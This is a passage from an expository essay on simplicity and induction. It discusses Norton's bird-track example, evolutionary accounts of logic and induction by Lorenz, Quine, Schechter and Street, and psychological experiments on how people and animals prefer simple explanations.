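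Norton illustrates this with bird tracks. Someone walking on a smooth beach finds a single line of prints, left, right, left, right, and concludes that one bird made them. Two one-legged birds could have made them by hopping one behind the other, but one bird is the simpler explanation. Further on, tracks cross the sand in all directions. The simplest explanation would again be one bird, which walked and flew from place to place. Yet nearly everyone would conclude that a flock made them. If we preferred fewer birds as such, we would infer one bird both times. We answer differently because we know that one-legged birds are rare and flocks are common. We can test Norton's diagnosis by keeping the tracks the same and changing the background facts. If we knew that only one bird lived on the island, we would conclude that it had made all the tracks.

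Norton says the same of fitting curves to data, the standard example of simplicity in science. Fitting a straight line first, then a quadratic, then a cubic works only if three facts hold. Measurement errors must disturb the true curve in the way the method assumes, the quantities on the axes must suit the subject, and, in the best cases, the order of the curves must match the order of the processes at work, from the strongest or most likely to the least. When analyzing tides, for example, scientists fit the largest effects of the moon and sun before the small corrections.

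The no-free-lunch theorem supports Norton on one point. If every bias that helps with some lamps hurts with others, then only facts about lamps can make a bias good. He treats Kelly's theorem as advice about searching. When Edwin Hubble proposed in 1929 that galaxies recede at speeds proportional to their distance, he could have fitted a tenth-degree polynomial to his data. A straight line was easier to work with, and if it had been wrong, new observations would have shown that much sooner. Norton points out that trying the straight line first is good advice even in a world where straight lines are no more common than such polynomials, so the advice can't be evidence that the straight line is true.

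Sterkenburg finds this picture too coarse. He agrees that a series of models does best when it matches the facts, but his comparison of a 44 per cent gain with a 2 per cent loss is meant to show that using a series is sensible even for someone who has no idea whether it matches them. He quotes Grünwald's remark that a strategy can be "clever" or "stupid" but not true or false. Norton could accept most of this, since his target is the principle that the simpler hypothesis is more likely to be true, and neither Sterkenburg nor Kelly defends it. He and Sterkenburg still disagree about whether anything general is left without that principle. Sterkenburg has shown that something general remains for learners whose future cases come from the same source as their past ones. Norton would probably reply that this condition is one more background fact, which holds for some subjects and not for others.

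Norton's view is harder to apply to the most famous case, Copernicus. In *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, another chapter of his book, Norton describes how Copernicus explained the loops in the planets' apparent motions, which all kept time with one another. In Ptolemy's system this shared timing was a coincidence. Copernicus attributed it to a single cause, that we watch the planets from a moving earth. Norton lists several ways of describing the advantage, such as fewer independent assumptions, greater harmony or better testing by the evidence, which supports his claim that "simplicity" has no single meaning. But the background fact is hard to identify, because in 1543 nobody had watched other solar systems as we have watched birds. The obvious candidate is that motions which keep time with one another usually have a common cause. That is so general that it begins to look like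 the sort of principle Norton denies, though he could reply that people had learned it from more familiar things and that it fails for some subjects.

If he is right about the birds, a preference for simple explanations partly reflects what a reasoner has already learned. Someone who grew up on the island with one bird would see a beach covered in tracks and think of a single bird, while a visitor used to flocks would think of a flock. Each would find their own explanation natural, and it would usually be correct where they come from.

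## Evolutionary explanations of logic and induction

Norton's islanders learned about birds during their own lives. Animals seem to have other expectations before they have had time to learn anything, and biologists usually explain these by the species' evolutionary history.

### Kant's categories as organs

Kant argued that people cannot get notions such as space, time and cause from experience, because they could have no experience without them. In *Kant's Doctrine of the A Priori in the Light of Contemporary Biology* (1941), the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz agreed that each person has these forms of thought before any experience, but he attributed them to the evolution of the species. They are the work of the nervous system, he argued, which, like other organs, was shaped by the conditions in which earlier generations lived. He concluded that a person's forms of thought suit the world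 before that person has met any of it, just as a horse's hoof suits the steppe before the horse is born and a fish's fin suits the water before the fish hatches.

A species can be said to have learned what its members know in advance, in the sense that animals whose nervous systems fitted the world badly left fewer descendants. Lorenz rejected the idea that some ancestor discovered causation and passed the discovery on. He held that our forms of thought no more came from experience than fins did.

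This origin gave Lorenz a reason to trust human thought and a reason to doubt it. A hoof that did not suit the ground at all would have killed the horse, so each form of thought that has survived must correspond to something real. But a hoof only has to suit the ground well enough for the horse to survive, and the fit between thought and the world may be just as rough. Lorenz compared the mind's picture of the world to a newspaper photograph, which looks right at arm's length but turns into dots under a magnifying glass. He thought physicists had reached the limits of that picture when they found that ordinary ideas of space and cause fail inside the atom.

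Other animals have coarser pictures of the world. A water shrew learns a route by heart, sniffing and feeling its way along until it can run it at speed. It doesn't notice when two loops of the route nearly touch, so it misses the short cut, and it has to learn the route afresh to run it backwards. Yet what it knows is correct as far as it goes, since the places do come in that order. Similarly, events that regularly follow one another are usually causally connected, which makes causal thinking useful to people. An animal that salivates when its keeper appears benefits from the same fact, though it has no idea of causes. Lorenz suspected that people overlook solutions just as the shrew overlooks short cuts.

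Kant said that the laws of thought bind every rational being, even an angel. Lorenz called this arrogance, and imagined a being that thinks differently from us. People can measure water by counting the vessels it fills, but this being judges the amount directly, as one might judge how full a rubber balloon is from the tension of its skin. It has no numbers, so it cannot grasp that two times two is four. If someone explained the equation, the being would reply that it is wrong, because no two vessels, rams or atoms are ever equal.

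Lorenz's example shows less than he wanted. A being without numbers has no view about two times two, so it does not believe the answer is five. When it objects to the equation, it gives a reason and treats "these are equal" as incompatible with "these differ". It therefore does what the constitutive argument requires of any thinker. Lorenz gives good reason to think that other minds could lack our arithmetic or our sense of space, but he does not describe a mind that reasons by laws of logic contrary to ours.

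### Quine's innate standard of similarity

Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, applied similar reasoning to induction. He began with Goodman's emeralds, and connected the puzzle with an innate flair that people have for sorting things into kinds. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To learn from examples, a learner has to count some new cases as similar to the old ones.
2. Any two things are similar in some respects and different in others. A blue emerald that somebody first examines in 2101 resembles today's green ones in being grue.
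3. So a learner needs a standard of similarity before it can learn anything from examples, and it cannot have got its first standard that way.
4. Animals whose standards led to bad predictions tended to die young, so the animals alive today have inherited standards that mostly work.

The first three steps restate the point that learning requires an inductive bias, and they apply to any learner, whatever its origin. Only the fourth step concerns evolution, and it explains why the standard that people start with is useful.

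*Evolution Quotes* (Evolving Thoughts, 2012) reproduces a passage in which Quine credits natural selection with our sense of similarity only "insofar as it fits in with regularities of nature". He adds that people revise this sense as they grow up, and that scientists eventually replace it with standards drawn from their theories. Colour was one of his examples. Grouping things by colour helps someone gathering fruit, but a chemist would learn little about emeralds or lettuce by classing them together. Other animals can start with different standards and prosper. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet light, so they can distinguish flowers that look identical to us.

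Selection does not favour a general expectation that the future will resemble the past. A young cuckoo that hatches in England in June leaves for Africa before the cold arrives, though it has known only summer. If it waited for evidence of winter, it would starve. It behaves as if the warmth will last until a certain date and then stop, which has the same form as expecting emeralds to be grue.

The fourth step also leaves a gap. Suppose two of our ancestors lived side by side, and one sorted things by green while the other sorted them by grue, with 2100 as the date. They would have picked the same fruit and avoided the same snakes, so neither would have had more children because of how they sorted things. Natural selection works through differences in what happens to animals, and this difference in sorting has not yet changed what happens to these two or their descendants. Selection can therefore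 explain why nobody now has a version of grue whose date fell in the Stone Age, but it cannot by itself explain why people don't have one whose date is still to come.

### Logic beyond food and danger

In *Could Evolution Explain Our Reliability about Logic?* (2013), Joshua Schechter tries to explain how people came to be mostly right about logical truths, which do not depend on us and which nobody perceives. He builds his explanation on cases in which logical inference helped our ancestors survive. Suppose they believed that a leopard was in one of two groves, and then saw that it was not in the one on the left. Those who concluded that it was in the one on the right were more likely to survive.

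David Lewis thought that our reliability about necessary truths needs no explanation, because someone who believes a necessary truth cannot be wrong. In *The Reliability Challenge and the Epistemology of Logic*, Schechter (2010) replied by imagining a person who showed no other sign of mathematical ability but reliably believed very complex theorems. We would want to know how this person did it, and we can ask the same about a species.

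The usefulness of deduction needs explaining, because a valid inference adds no information. Someone who believes that a leopard is in one of two groves, and that it is not in the left one, already has the information that it is in the right one. Schechter answers that people need information in a usable form before they can act on it. In this example, the person must put the two beliefs together before using them to avoid the right grove. Deduction also lets people combine information they get at different times and from different sources.

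This explains why some deduction helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but human logic seems to go well beyond anything that could have helped them. Selection could have favoured correct reasoning about food, danger, mates and shelter, but people apply the same rules to algebraic geometry and the geology of Mars. The rules also work for statements of any complexity, when selection could have favoured correct reasoning with only fairly simple ones. Finally, valid rules never lead from truth to falsehood in any possible world, although only their reliability in the actual world could have helped our ancestors.

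Schechter treats this extra reach as a by-product. Our ancestors needed rules that were reliable over a limited range and easy for a brain to store and use. A rule for inferring "q" from "p or q" and "not p" could be restricted to claims about leopards, but the brain would then have to store an extra condition and check it each time. The unrestricted rule is easier to store and use, and it works just as well on leopards, so our ancestors ended up with a rule that also works outside the range they needed.

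The same answer might explain why people don't sort things by grue, since a sense of similarity that switched in 2100 would need a way to tell the date. But whether one rule takes fewer resources than another depends on the brain that uses it, just as the length of a program depends on the computer. Schechter's claim about resources is plausible, but it is about how brains work, and he supports it by reflecting on the rules rather than by studying brains.

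Stephen Stich had raised the more general worry that selection favours useful beliefs whether or not they are true. An animal that flees from every rustle will usually be wrong that a leopard is near, but it may outlive one that waits to be sure. Schechter grants this, but thinks it matters less for deduction. The animal can err on the safe side about one danger, whereas a rule of inference applies to every subject, so there is no single safe side on which to err. He also suggests that accuracy benefited our ancestors when they made long-term plans. Such plans combine many pieces of information, and failure can do serious harm, but there is usually time to think.

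### A skill or an invention

Schechter claims only to have shown that an evolutionary explanation is possible. Seitz (2020), in *A Mind Selected by Needs*, wants evidence that our ancestors ever needed deductive logic, and doubts that they did, since a plan only requires steps that work often enough, even if they have conceivable counterexamples.

Seitz's evidence comes from what early humans made. The wooden hunting spears from Schöningen in Germany are about 400,000 years old. Their makers cut down young trees, removed the branches and bark, and placed each spear's centre of gravity about a third of the way from one end, as in a modern javelin. They first had to make several stone tools. This work required combining knowledge of many different things, so Seitz infers that selection favoured reasoning not tied to one subject. Hunters too far apart to signal to each other also had to draw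 the same conclusions from the same facts, or their joint plan would fail. He therefore infers that selection favoured a readiness to follow shared standards of reasoning.

Neither ability amounts to deductive logic, which on his account probably began in Athens about 2,500 years ago as a way of winning debates. If every step of an argument is valid, there is no counterexample, so an opponent who has accepted the premises must either accept the conclusion or withdraw a premise. People then learned deduction from one another, as they learn to read.

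The disagreement with Schechter is smaller than it sounds. In a footnote, Seitz allows that some deductive steps, such as disjunctive syllogism (the inference about the two groves), may have been in use since the time of the spears. Kripke's adoption problem also suggests that the Athenians could not have taught the most basic rules to anyone who lacked them. But they could have added the explicit demand that an argument have no counterexamples.

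Seitz goes further and concludes that the laws of logic are historically contingent artefacts, not norms for reasoning in general. The history does not establish this. The proof that the square root of 2 is not a fraction is also Greek, yet the result is true everywhere.

In *The Evolution of Knowledge*, David Papineau proposes that theoretical rationality as a whole is a by-product of other abilities. By theoretical rationality he means the ability to form accurate beliefs on a wide range of subjects. Untrained people often seem bad at this. Suppose 1 per cent of people have a certain cancer, and a test detects every case but also gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of those without it. Someone who tests positive has about a 9 per cent chance of having the cancer, but most people badly misjudge this chance. Yet humans have sent people to the moon. Papineau attributes their success to two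 other abilities, understanding minds and working out means to ends. Roughly, someone who knows that beliefs can be false, and who can choose a means to an end, can look for methods that produce true beliefs. He adds that selection may later have encouraged the pursuit of truth directly. If he is right, people adopted the more demanding human norms for a purpose, and another reasoner with the same two abilities could adopt them too.

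### Whether an evolved norm is a contingent one

A trait can evolve because every animal with a certain task needs something like it. Eyes evolved many times, and those of an octopus are much like ours. Lorenz says that fins evolved independently in fishes, reptiles, birds, mammals, cephalopods, snails, crayfish and arrow worms, and that the properties of water determined their form. So even if people have their norms because of evolution, and evolution could have gone differently, it doesn't follow that other minds may have different norms. If forms of thought are like fins, as Lorenz believed, we should expect unrelated thinkers to share many of them, which fits badly with his remarks about angels.

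Repeated evolution does not prove that a trait is necessary, however. Anything that drives itself through water has to push water backwards, but fins are only one way of doing so. They evolved repeatedly in animals, while ships use propellers. A norm of reasoning might be unavoidable, like pushing water, or one solution among several, like fins. Studying more animals will not settle which it is, because they all grow from cells and face similar limits.

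Lorenz also compared species to witnesses, whose separate accounts of an event are more credible if they agree. The comparison is good, but the witnesses have to be independent. Shrews and people inherited much of their nervous systems from a common ancestor, so it is not surprising that both can learn the order of places along a path. Agreement between people and octopuses would be better evidence, because their nervous systems evolved more independently.

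Evolution might also bear on what gives a norm its authority. Sharon Street's *Evolution and the Normativity of Epistemic Reasons* (2009) takes as its epigraph Quine's remark that animals whose inductions always fail show a "pathetic but praiseworthy tendency" to die without offspring. We take the fact that every tiger so far encountered ate meat as a reason to believe that the next one will too. Street asks whether this fact would be a reason regardless of what anyone thought, as realists hold, or whether our own attitudes make it one.

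Street argues for the second answer. The philosopher Selim Berker reconstructs her reasoning in a course handout, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011). Street grants that past tigers make it more likely that the next one will eat meat, and asks what makes this likelihood a reason for belief. Suppose that believing something requires treating evidence of its truth as a reason to believe it. Then no believer could be badly wrong about what counts as a reason, and Street infers that reasons depend on believers' attitudes. If belief doesn't require this, realists must explain why evolved creatures treat the right things as reasons. Ancestors who expected tigers to eat meat survived because tigers did eat meat, and this explanation doesn't involve any independent facts about reasons. If such facts exist, it looks like a coincidence that our attitudes match them.

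Berker finds a mistake in the part of the argument about what belief requires. Street imagines a man called Ben, who treats only amusing considerations as reasons for or against believing that there is no intelligent life on the moon. Berker replies that even if Ben has no real beliefs about life on the moon, he can still have beliefs about reasons. He might weigh everything that bears on the matter, including the opinions of respected philosophers, and conclude that the moon's lack of water is no reason to think it lifeless. Ben would then be a genuine believer with a false belief about reasons, but Street's argument requires that no such believer is possible. Berker also responds to the evolutionary part of the argument, saying that coincidence and selection for tracking the truth may not be the only options, and that the match need not have a causal explanation.

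*Street on evolution and the normativity of epistemic reasons* (Evers, 2015) likewise concludes that neither side of the dilemma poses much of a problem. *Does Evolutionary Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?* (Berker, 2014) argues more generally that, for the most part, we can't learn what ultimately grounds norms from evolution's influence on our judgements.

Even if Street is right, inductive norms might apply to every agent. On one version of her view, an agent must have beliefs. If anything with beliefs must also treat evidence as a reason, then those norms depend on attitudes that every agent has.

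### Using induction to explain induction

These arguments assume the theory of evolution, but biologists accepted that theory by induction from fossils, living species and the results of breeding. They also preferred common descent because it explains many facts with few assumptions. Defending induction or simplicity by appealing to evolution is therefore circular, and Hume made the same objection to defending induction by its past success.

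The circularity objection works only against someone who uses evolution to justify our norms of reasoning. Using evolution to explain where those norms came from is no more circular than using one's eyes to study eyes. Circularity is also a problem for a sceptic who argues that we should distrust human reasoning on remote subjects because selection fitted it for food and danger. The evolution of the mind is itself a remote subject, so, as Schechter points out, the sceptic's conclusion should undermine our trust in the reasoning that produced it.

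Yudkowsky defended this kind of reflection in a 2008 essay, "Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom". He asks why he should trust Occam's razor, and considers how well simple explanations have worked. To answer the same question about his brain, he considers how it evolved and what mistakes it tends to make. He admits that he is using his brain and the razor to do this, but he has no other mind to examine his own with. He thinks we should go on questioning every rule, using everything else we know, instead of declaring some rule beyond question. He distinguishes this from an ordinary circular argument, in which someone assumes the conclusion and stops.

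A counterinductivist could do the same exercise and be equally satisfied. Yudkowsky raises a version of this worry, asking whether most randomly generated minds would settle into consistent error. He answers that natural selection produced our minds, so they are not random. This answer also depends on induction, so it gives the counterinductivist no reason to change.

Reflecting on our reasoning can still expose its faults. People used their own reasoning to discover how badly they interpret medical tests, and then found a better method. They might also have discovered that evolution was unlikely to produce brains that predict anything well, which would have counted against induction by its own standards. Instead, they found that good prediction helps animals survive, which offers some reassurance to people who already reason inductively.

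### Simplicity from mutation

Selection acts only on the variants that mutation supplies, and simple forms may have an advantage before selection begins. The Oxford physicist Ard Louis argues this in the abstract of an Imperial College London talk, *Does evolution have a built-in Occam's razor?*, using the old example of monkeys at typewriters.

If a monkey hits the keys of a fifty-key typewriter at random, the chance that its first thousand characters will be "ab" repeated five hundred times is 1 in 50^1000, the same as for any particular patternless text of that length. Suppose instead that a computer runs whatever the monkey types as a Python program. The fifteen characters print("ab"*500) produce the repeated text, and the chance that the monkey types them first is 1 in 50^15, which is still tiny but vastly greater than before. Most patternless texts have no program much shorter than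 themselves, so the computer hardly helps the monkey to produce them. Solomonoff's prior rests on the same idea, with coin tosses in place of the monkey.

Genes are more like a program than like its output, because they direct a leaf's growth rather than list the position of every cell. Mutations change these directions. Using the same directions for both halves of a leaf takes fewer directions than having a separate set for each half, so random changes should produce symmetrical leaves more often than lopsided ones. Louis argues that simple forms are exponentially more likely to arise in this way.

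In a later talk, Louis cites several kinds of evidence. Many known protein complexes, which are clusters of protein molecules, are highly symmetrical, as Iain Johnston and colleagues reported in *PNAS* in 2022. Among flowering plants, complex leaf shapes have evolved into simple ones at a much higher rate than the reverse. Selection might explain part of both patterns, since symmetry could help a protein work and simple leaves could suit more places. Biomorphs, creatures that Richard Dawkins generated by computer from a few numerical genes, are easier to interpret because researchers can vary the genes at random without selecting anything. The program is still strongly biased towards simple forms.

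Louis's argument also avoids one difficulty with Solomonoff's prior, which is that someone has to choose the computer. In Louis's argument, the way organisms develop determines which forms take few instructions. "Simple" then means simple for that developmental machinery, and other machinery might favour other forms.

So far, however, the evidence is about the forms of bodies, not beliefs. The abstract of the Imperial talk suggests that a similar principle may help to explain why neural networks generalise well. For brains, one would have to show that simple structures are also more likely to arise, and then that they lead organisms to prefer simple hypotheses. A simple structure need not produce that preference. "Expect what happened last time" and "expect the opposite of what happened last time" are about equally simple rules, so mutation might produce both, and selection would have to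 remove the bad one.

Mutation may also partly explain why people do not sort things by grue. If doing so would require a clock in the brain, mutation would seldom produce one, and the clock would not benefit its owner before 2100. Cuckoos have something like a clock, but they need it every autumn to migrate.

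## Experiments on people and other animals

Anyone who explains human norms by evolution assumes that people prefer simple hypotheses and reason by rules of logic. Psychologists have tested both assumptions, and the results are more mixed than everyone's agreement about the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 suggests.

### One cause or two

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo (2007) asked students for the most satisfying explanation of an alien's symptoms. For example, an alien has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms, Morad's disease causes only the sore minttels, and a Humel infection causes only the spots. With no further information, 96 per cent of the students chose the single disease over the pair.

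The students' choice of Tritchet's syndrome over the two other diseases doesn't by itself show a preference for simplicity. If each disease independently affects one alien in ten, one in ten has Tritchet's syndrome and only one in a hundred has both of the others. Many of the students justified their choice by saying that one disease was more likely than two.

Lombrozo therefore told another 144 students how common each disease was among 750 aliens. Tritchet's syndrome always affected 50, while the figures for the other two diseases varied. If those two diseases affected 268 and 280 aliens, for example, about 100 aliens should have both, so the pair was twice as probable as the single disease. In a further experiment, 108 students watched the results of tests on 75 aliens for each disease, in the same proportions, instead of being given figures.

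| Aliens expected to have both other diseases, against 50 with Tritchet's | Chose Tritchet's after reading figures | Chose Tritchet's after watching tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 96% |
| 56 | 89% | 59% |
| 73 | 61% | not tried |
| 100 | 67% | 56% |
| 504 | 39% | 41% |

The students who read figures answered, as a group, as if they had started out thinking one cause about four times as probable as two, and had then weighed the figures correctly. When the figures made the pair of diseases twice as probable as the single disease, this prior would change the odds for the single disease from 1 to 2 to 4 to 2, a probability of 67 per cent, and 67 per cent of the students chose it. But this describes the group better than it describes any one student, because a student who thought the single disease 67 per cent probable and wanted to be right would choose it every time.

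The factor of four is hard to defend. The figures already reflect how rarely the two diseases occur together, so adding a penalty for the second disease counts that rarity twice.

Most of the students knew how to combine the figures, since 69 per cent solved a separate problem of the same kind, but many apparently didn't think to do so here. Lombrozo repeated the case with 73 aliens and added a sentence giving the number with each pair of diseases. The share choosing the single disease fell from 61 to 17 per cent. Asking for the "most likely" explanation, without the extra sentence, lowered it only to 46 per cent. People seem to rely on simplicity when they aren't given the probabilities directly.

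*Inside Ockham's Razor*, by Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, found that people also prefer simple explanations because they overlook the causes an explanation leaves out. Suppose an antique clock runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs would cause both faults, worn gears only the first, and a winding malfunction only the second. If each defect is present in 80 per cent of such clocks, someone who ignores absent defects would give the spring-plugs a probability of 80 per cent and the other two defects together 64 per cent. But the spring-plugs are the sole defect only if two common defects are absent, and the probability of that combination is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 3.2 per cent. The probability that a clock has the other two defects and sound spring-plugs is 12.8 per cent, because only one common defect has to be absent. In three studies with 982 people in the United States, participants tended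 to ignore the absent causes even when the explanations mentioned them. They did so less when the absences made a difference to the effects.

Young children show the preference for simplicity too. In an experiment that Bonawitz and Lombrozo describe in *Occam's Rattle* (2012), four- and five-year-olds learned that a red chip made a toy light up, a green chip made its fan spin, and a blue chip did both. The experimenter then knocked over a bag of chips, apparently by accident, the toy lit up and spun, and the children had to say what had fallen in. When a blue chip was as probable as a red and a green together, eight of sixteen children said a blue chip, one said a red and a green, and the rest gave other answers. When the pair was six times as probable, five said blue and ten said red and green. Adults gave the pair more often than the children in every condition, and their answers fitted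 the probabilities with no added preference for simplicity. The samples are small, but a second experiment, with a mechanical claw and different colours, gave similar results. Children of four have already seen many things happen from a single cause, so they may have learned the preference from experience.

### When complexity seems better

People do not always favour the simpler hypothesis. In *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019) told people about elves who sometimes have feverish muffets or wrinkled ears. A Yewlie infection can cause either symptom, Hepz's disease can cause the first, and Aeona's syndrome can cause the second. Some participants judged whether an elf picked at random was more likely to have only the Yewlie infection or both of the other diseases. On a scale from −5 for the single disease to 5 for the pair, their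 average was −2.19, in favour of the single disease. The other participants judged whether an elf with only the Yewlie infection or an elf with both of the other diseases was more likely to develop both symptoms. Their average was 1.41, in favour of the elf with two diseases.

Nothing in the story supports that second judgement. If each disease causes each of its symptoms half the time, independently, every elf has a one-in-four chance of developing both symptoms. Johnson and colleagues conclude that people use a pair of "opponent heuristics", taking simplicity as a sign that a hypothesis was probable beforehand and complexity as a sign that it fits the evidence. Both rules are often right, but the second fails here because the diseases have no adjustable numbers like those that let a more complex polynomial fit data better.

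The balance between the two heuristics depends on the subject. When diseases always caused their symptoms, so that both explanations fitted perfectly, people leaned 3.81 points towards the single cause. When the diseases usually caused the symptoms, people leaned between 2.5 and 3 points towards it, although the experimenters had kept the two explanations equally good. People also favoured single causes more strongly for ultraviolet waves than for the strengths of volleyball teams. When asked only what was probable beforehand, they leaned 1.11 points towards one cause in physical cases and showed no clear preference in social ones. The preference also depends on how the causes are arranged. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* describes an experiment with 544 adults. They strongly preferred one cause to two when there were two independent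 effects to explain, but only modestly when the two causes had to combine to produce one effect. In a third arrangement, the preference reversed.

This is roughly what Norton would predict. If "simplicity" stands for background facts, people should prefer fewer causes in subjects where they believe causes are few. Yet the students knew nothing about Zorg except what Lombrozo told them, and they still preferred fewer causes, which looks like evidence of a more general preference. Norton could reply that Treda's complaints are still diseases, and that the students knew most diseases are rare.

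### Rules that are hard to learn

A simple diagnosis names few causes, but description length can measure the simplicity of any rule that someone can state. In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), Jacob Feldman tested whether this length predicts how hard a rule is to learn. He showed people drawings of amoebas that differed in three or four ways, such as the size, shape and shading of the nucleus. Some belonged to a new species and the rest did not. People studied the whole set for ten to twenty seconds, then saw the amoebas one at a time and said whether each one belonged to the species.

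Feldman defined a rule's length as the number of features, counting repetitions, in its shortest statement using only "and", "or" and "not". "Large and dark, or large and light" mentions four features but shortens to "large", so its length is one. "Large and dark, or small and light" cannot be shortened, so its length is four. Across 41 kinds of rule, people made more mistakes as length increased. They also did better when the new species was the smaller of the two groups. Together, the two effects accounted for about half of the variation in accuracy.

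Feldman concluded that the difficulty of a rule reflects its intrinsic mathematical complexity rather than a human peculiarity. But the hardest rule in his best-known set is short in English: an amoeba belongs if it has an even number of the features "large", "dark" and "round". The rule takes ten mentions of features to state in Feldman's language only because that language has no word for "even". A learner that had one would count this rule among the shortest, just as a speaker of grue has a short word where we need a long phrase. The results are therefore better evidence about the language in which people learn than about complexity as such. *Quantification and the language of thought* makes a proposal about that language. It proposes that people generalise more readily over objects than over features, and "an even number of its features" is a generalisation over features.

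The match is also less exact than Feldman claimed. For the six kinds of rule in that set, he gives lengths of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which agree with the order of difficulty earlier psychologists had found. But he used approximate methods to shorten the rules, and at least one of the 6s should be lower. "Small and not both dark and round, or large, light and round" picks out the same four amoebas as "light and round, or small and not round", which has length 4. By his measure, this rule should be as easy as the second-easiest one, but people find it harder. The broad trend across the other kinds of rule doesn't depend on this one.

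### Passing answers down a chain

Lombrozo and Feldman each had to decide beforehand what would count as simple. With a method called iterated learning, researchers can look for people's priors without making that decision. It works like the game in which children whisper a message along a line:

1. A learner studies some data and forms a hypothesis about what produced them.
2. The learner uses the hypothesis to answer new questions.
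3. The answers become the data for a second learner, who does not know where they came from.
4. The second learner's answers go to a third, and so on.

Suppose a line either rises or falls, and every learner in a chain begins 80 per cent confident that it rises. The first learner sees an observation from the true line, and each later learner sees one from the line the previous learner settled on. Each observation is noisy and points the right way nine times in ten. The learner then adopts each hypothesis with the probability that Bayes's rule gives it, so the probability of "rises" is 97 per cent after an observation that points to it and 31 per cent after one that points to "falls". If the true line falls, the first learner has a 37 per cent chance of concluding that it rises. That chance is 57 per cent for the second learner, 68 per cent for the third, and almost exactly 80 per cent, the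 prior, for the tenth. If the true line rises, the chance comes down to the same figure.

This happens because only the first learner sees the original data, while every learner uses the prior. As hypotheses pass from learner to learner, their probabilities move towards those of the prior, and once they match, they stay the same.

Psychologists in Louisiana, California and Australia divided 288 students into 32 chains of nine. Each student saw a horizontal bar on a screen and had to set the height of a vertical one. Students received corrections on the first fifty trials but not on the next fifty, and their uncorrected answers were used to train the next student in the chain. The first student in each chain learned from pairs of lengths that followed a rising straight line, a falling one or a U-shaped curve, or that were matched at random. Within nine generations, 28 of the 32 chains had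 settled on a rising straight line and three on a falling one. The remaining chain had not settled.

The students evidently shared a strong expectation that wasn't only about simplicity. A falling straight line has as many adjustable numbers as a rising one, and its formula is hardly longer. All eight chains that began with a falling line passed it on for at least one generation, but six later abandoned it. People may have learned that when one size increases, others usually do too.

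The method also depends on how learners choose hypotheses. If they always adopt the most probable one, instead of choosing in proportion to probability, the chain can exaggerate a slight preference, and its end point no longer shows how strong the prior was. Griffiths, Christian and Kalish applied the method to categories in *Using category structures to test iterated learning*, and in their version a person's answers could also be given back to the same person as new material. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Iterated Learning*, the idea goes back to Frederic Bartlett's work on memory, and biologists have used it with songbirds. Researchers have since run such chains on language models.

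### Four cards and a cup

Most people fail a logic puzzle that the English psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966, which suggests that people don't always reason by the rules of logic. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The answer is the A and the 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose the A and the 4, or the A alone. In the early experiments about 4 per cent chose correctly.

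How well people do on the task depends greatly on what the rule is about. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students in Florida to imagine checking whether drinkers were obeying the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over nineteen. The cards showed "beer", "Coke", "16" and "22". Nearly three-quarters of the students correctly chose "beer" and "16", though none solved the version with letters and numbers. This is some evidence against Schechter's suggestion that people inherited unrestricted rules of inference, because a person with an unrestricted rule for finding counterexamples should do equally well on both versions.

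People do use some logic in Wason's puzzle. About nine in ten turn over the A, so they see that the rule applies to it. Choosing the 4 may even be sensible outside the laboratory, as Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994. Someone who suspects that oysters are making guests ill will learn more by questioning the guests who ate oysters and the guests who are ill than by questioning the healthy ones, most of whom never ate an oyster. A healthy guest who ate oysters would refute the rule, but finding one among the healthy guests could take a long time. On this account, people treat the puzzle as a problem about gathering evidence.

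Nicoló Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues (2018) studied inference in infants of twelve and nineteen months by tracking their eyes as they watched films. The films showed two objects with identical tops, such as a dinosaur and a flower. Both went behind a screen, and a cup scooped one of them up so that only its top showed. Then the dinosaur came out from behind the screen, so the flower had to be in the cup. The infants looked longer when the cup turned out to hold a dinosaur, as infants do at things they didn't expect. Their pupils also widened when the inference became possible, which suggests that they were working something out.

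Critics have proposed that an infant could do this without any notion of "or". The infant might guess at once that the cup holds the dinosaur, then change that guess after seeing the dinosaur elsewhere. Shanti Mody and Susan Carey had used a harder test in 2016. They hid one sticker in one pair of cups and another sticker in a second pair, then showed the child that one cup in the first pair was empty. The other cup in that pair must hold a sticker, whereas each cup in the second pair has only an even chance of holding one. Three-year-olds tended to choose the certain cup, but two-and-a-half-year-olds did not. Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues reported in 2021 that monkeys passed a similar test with food.

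A creature could also pass the test by keeping rough odds on each cup, without explicitly following a rule of inference. This possibility matters to psychologists who want to know when children acquire "or", but less to the constitutive argument, which requires only that a thinker treat some possibilities as excluding others. A monkey that stops reaching for the empty cup and chooses the one paired with it seems to do that.

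### The odd shape out

Monkeys seem to share this much logic with people, but they may lack other human preferences. In a 2021 paper in *PNAS*, Mathias Sablé-Meyer and colleagues tested a preference for regular shapes. They showed people six four-sided figures and asked them to find the one with a corner out of place. The other five had the same shape at different sizes and angles. The eleven basic shapes ranged from squares to figures with no equal sides, parallel sides or right angles. The misplaced corner always moved by the same amount, but people found it much more easily when the basic shape was regular.

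French adults and kindergartners showed this effect, and so did adults with little or no schooling from the Himba, a herding people of northern Namibia. Baboons learned to pick the odd one out with other pictures, but with the quadrilaterals they did no better on regular shapes than on irregular ones, even after long training.

The researchers compared two models of how the task might be done. A neural network of a kind that engineers train to recognise objects in photographs predicted which shapes the baboons would find hard. A model that described each figure by a list of exact properties, such as which sides were parallel and which angles were equal, predicted the errors that people made. Moving a corner destroys several of these properties in a square but few in an irregular figure, which has few to begin with. The researchers took the difference between the models as a sign that people,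 unlike baboons, describe even simple shapes in something like a language, in which regular shapes have short descriptions. The comparison does not establish this, because a different network might reproduce the human pattern. Declan Campbell and colleagues later obtained that pattern from networks trained to compare shapes, without giving them any list of properties.

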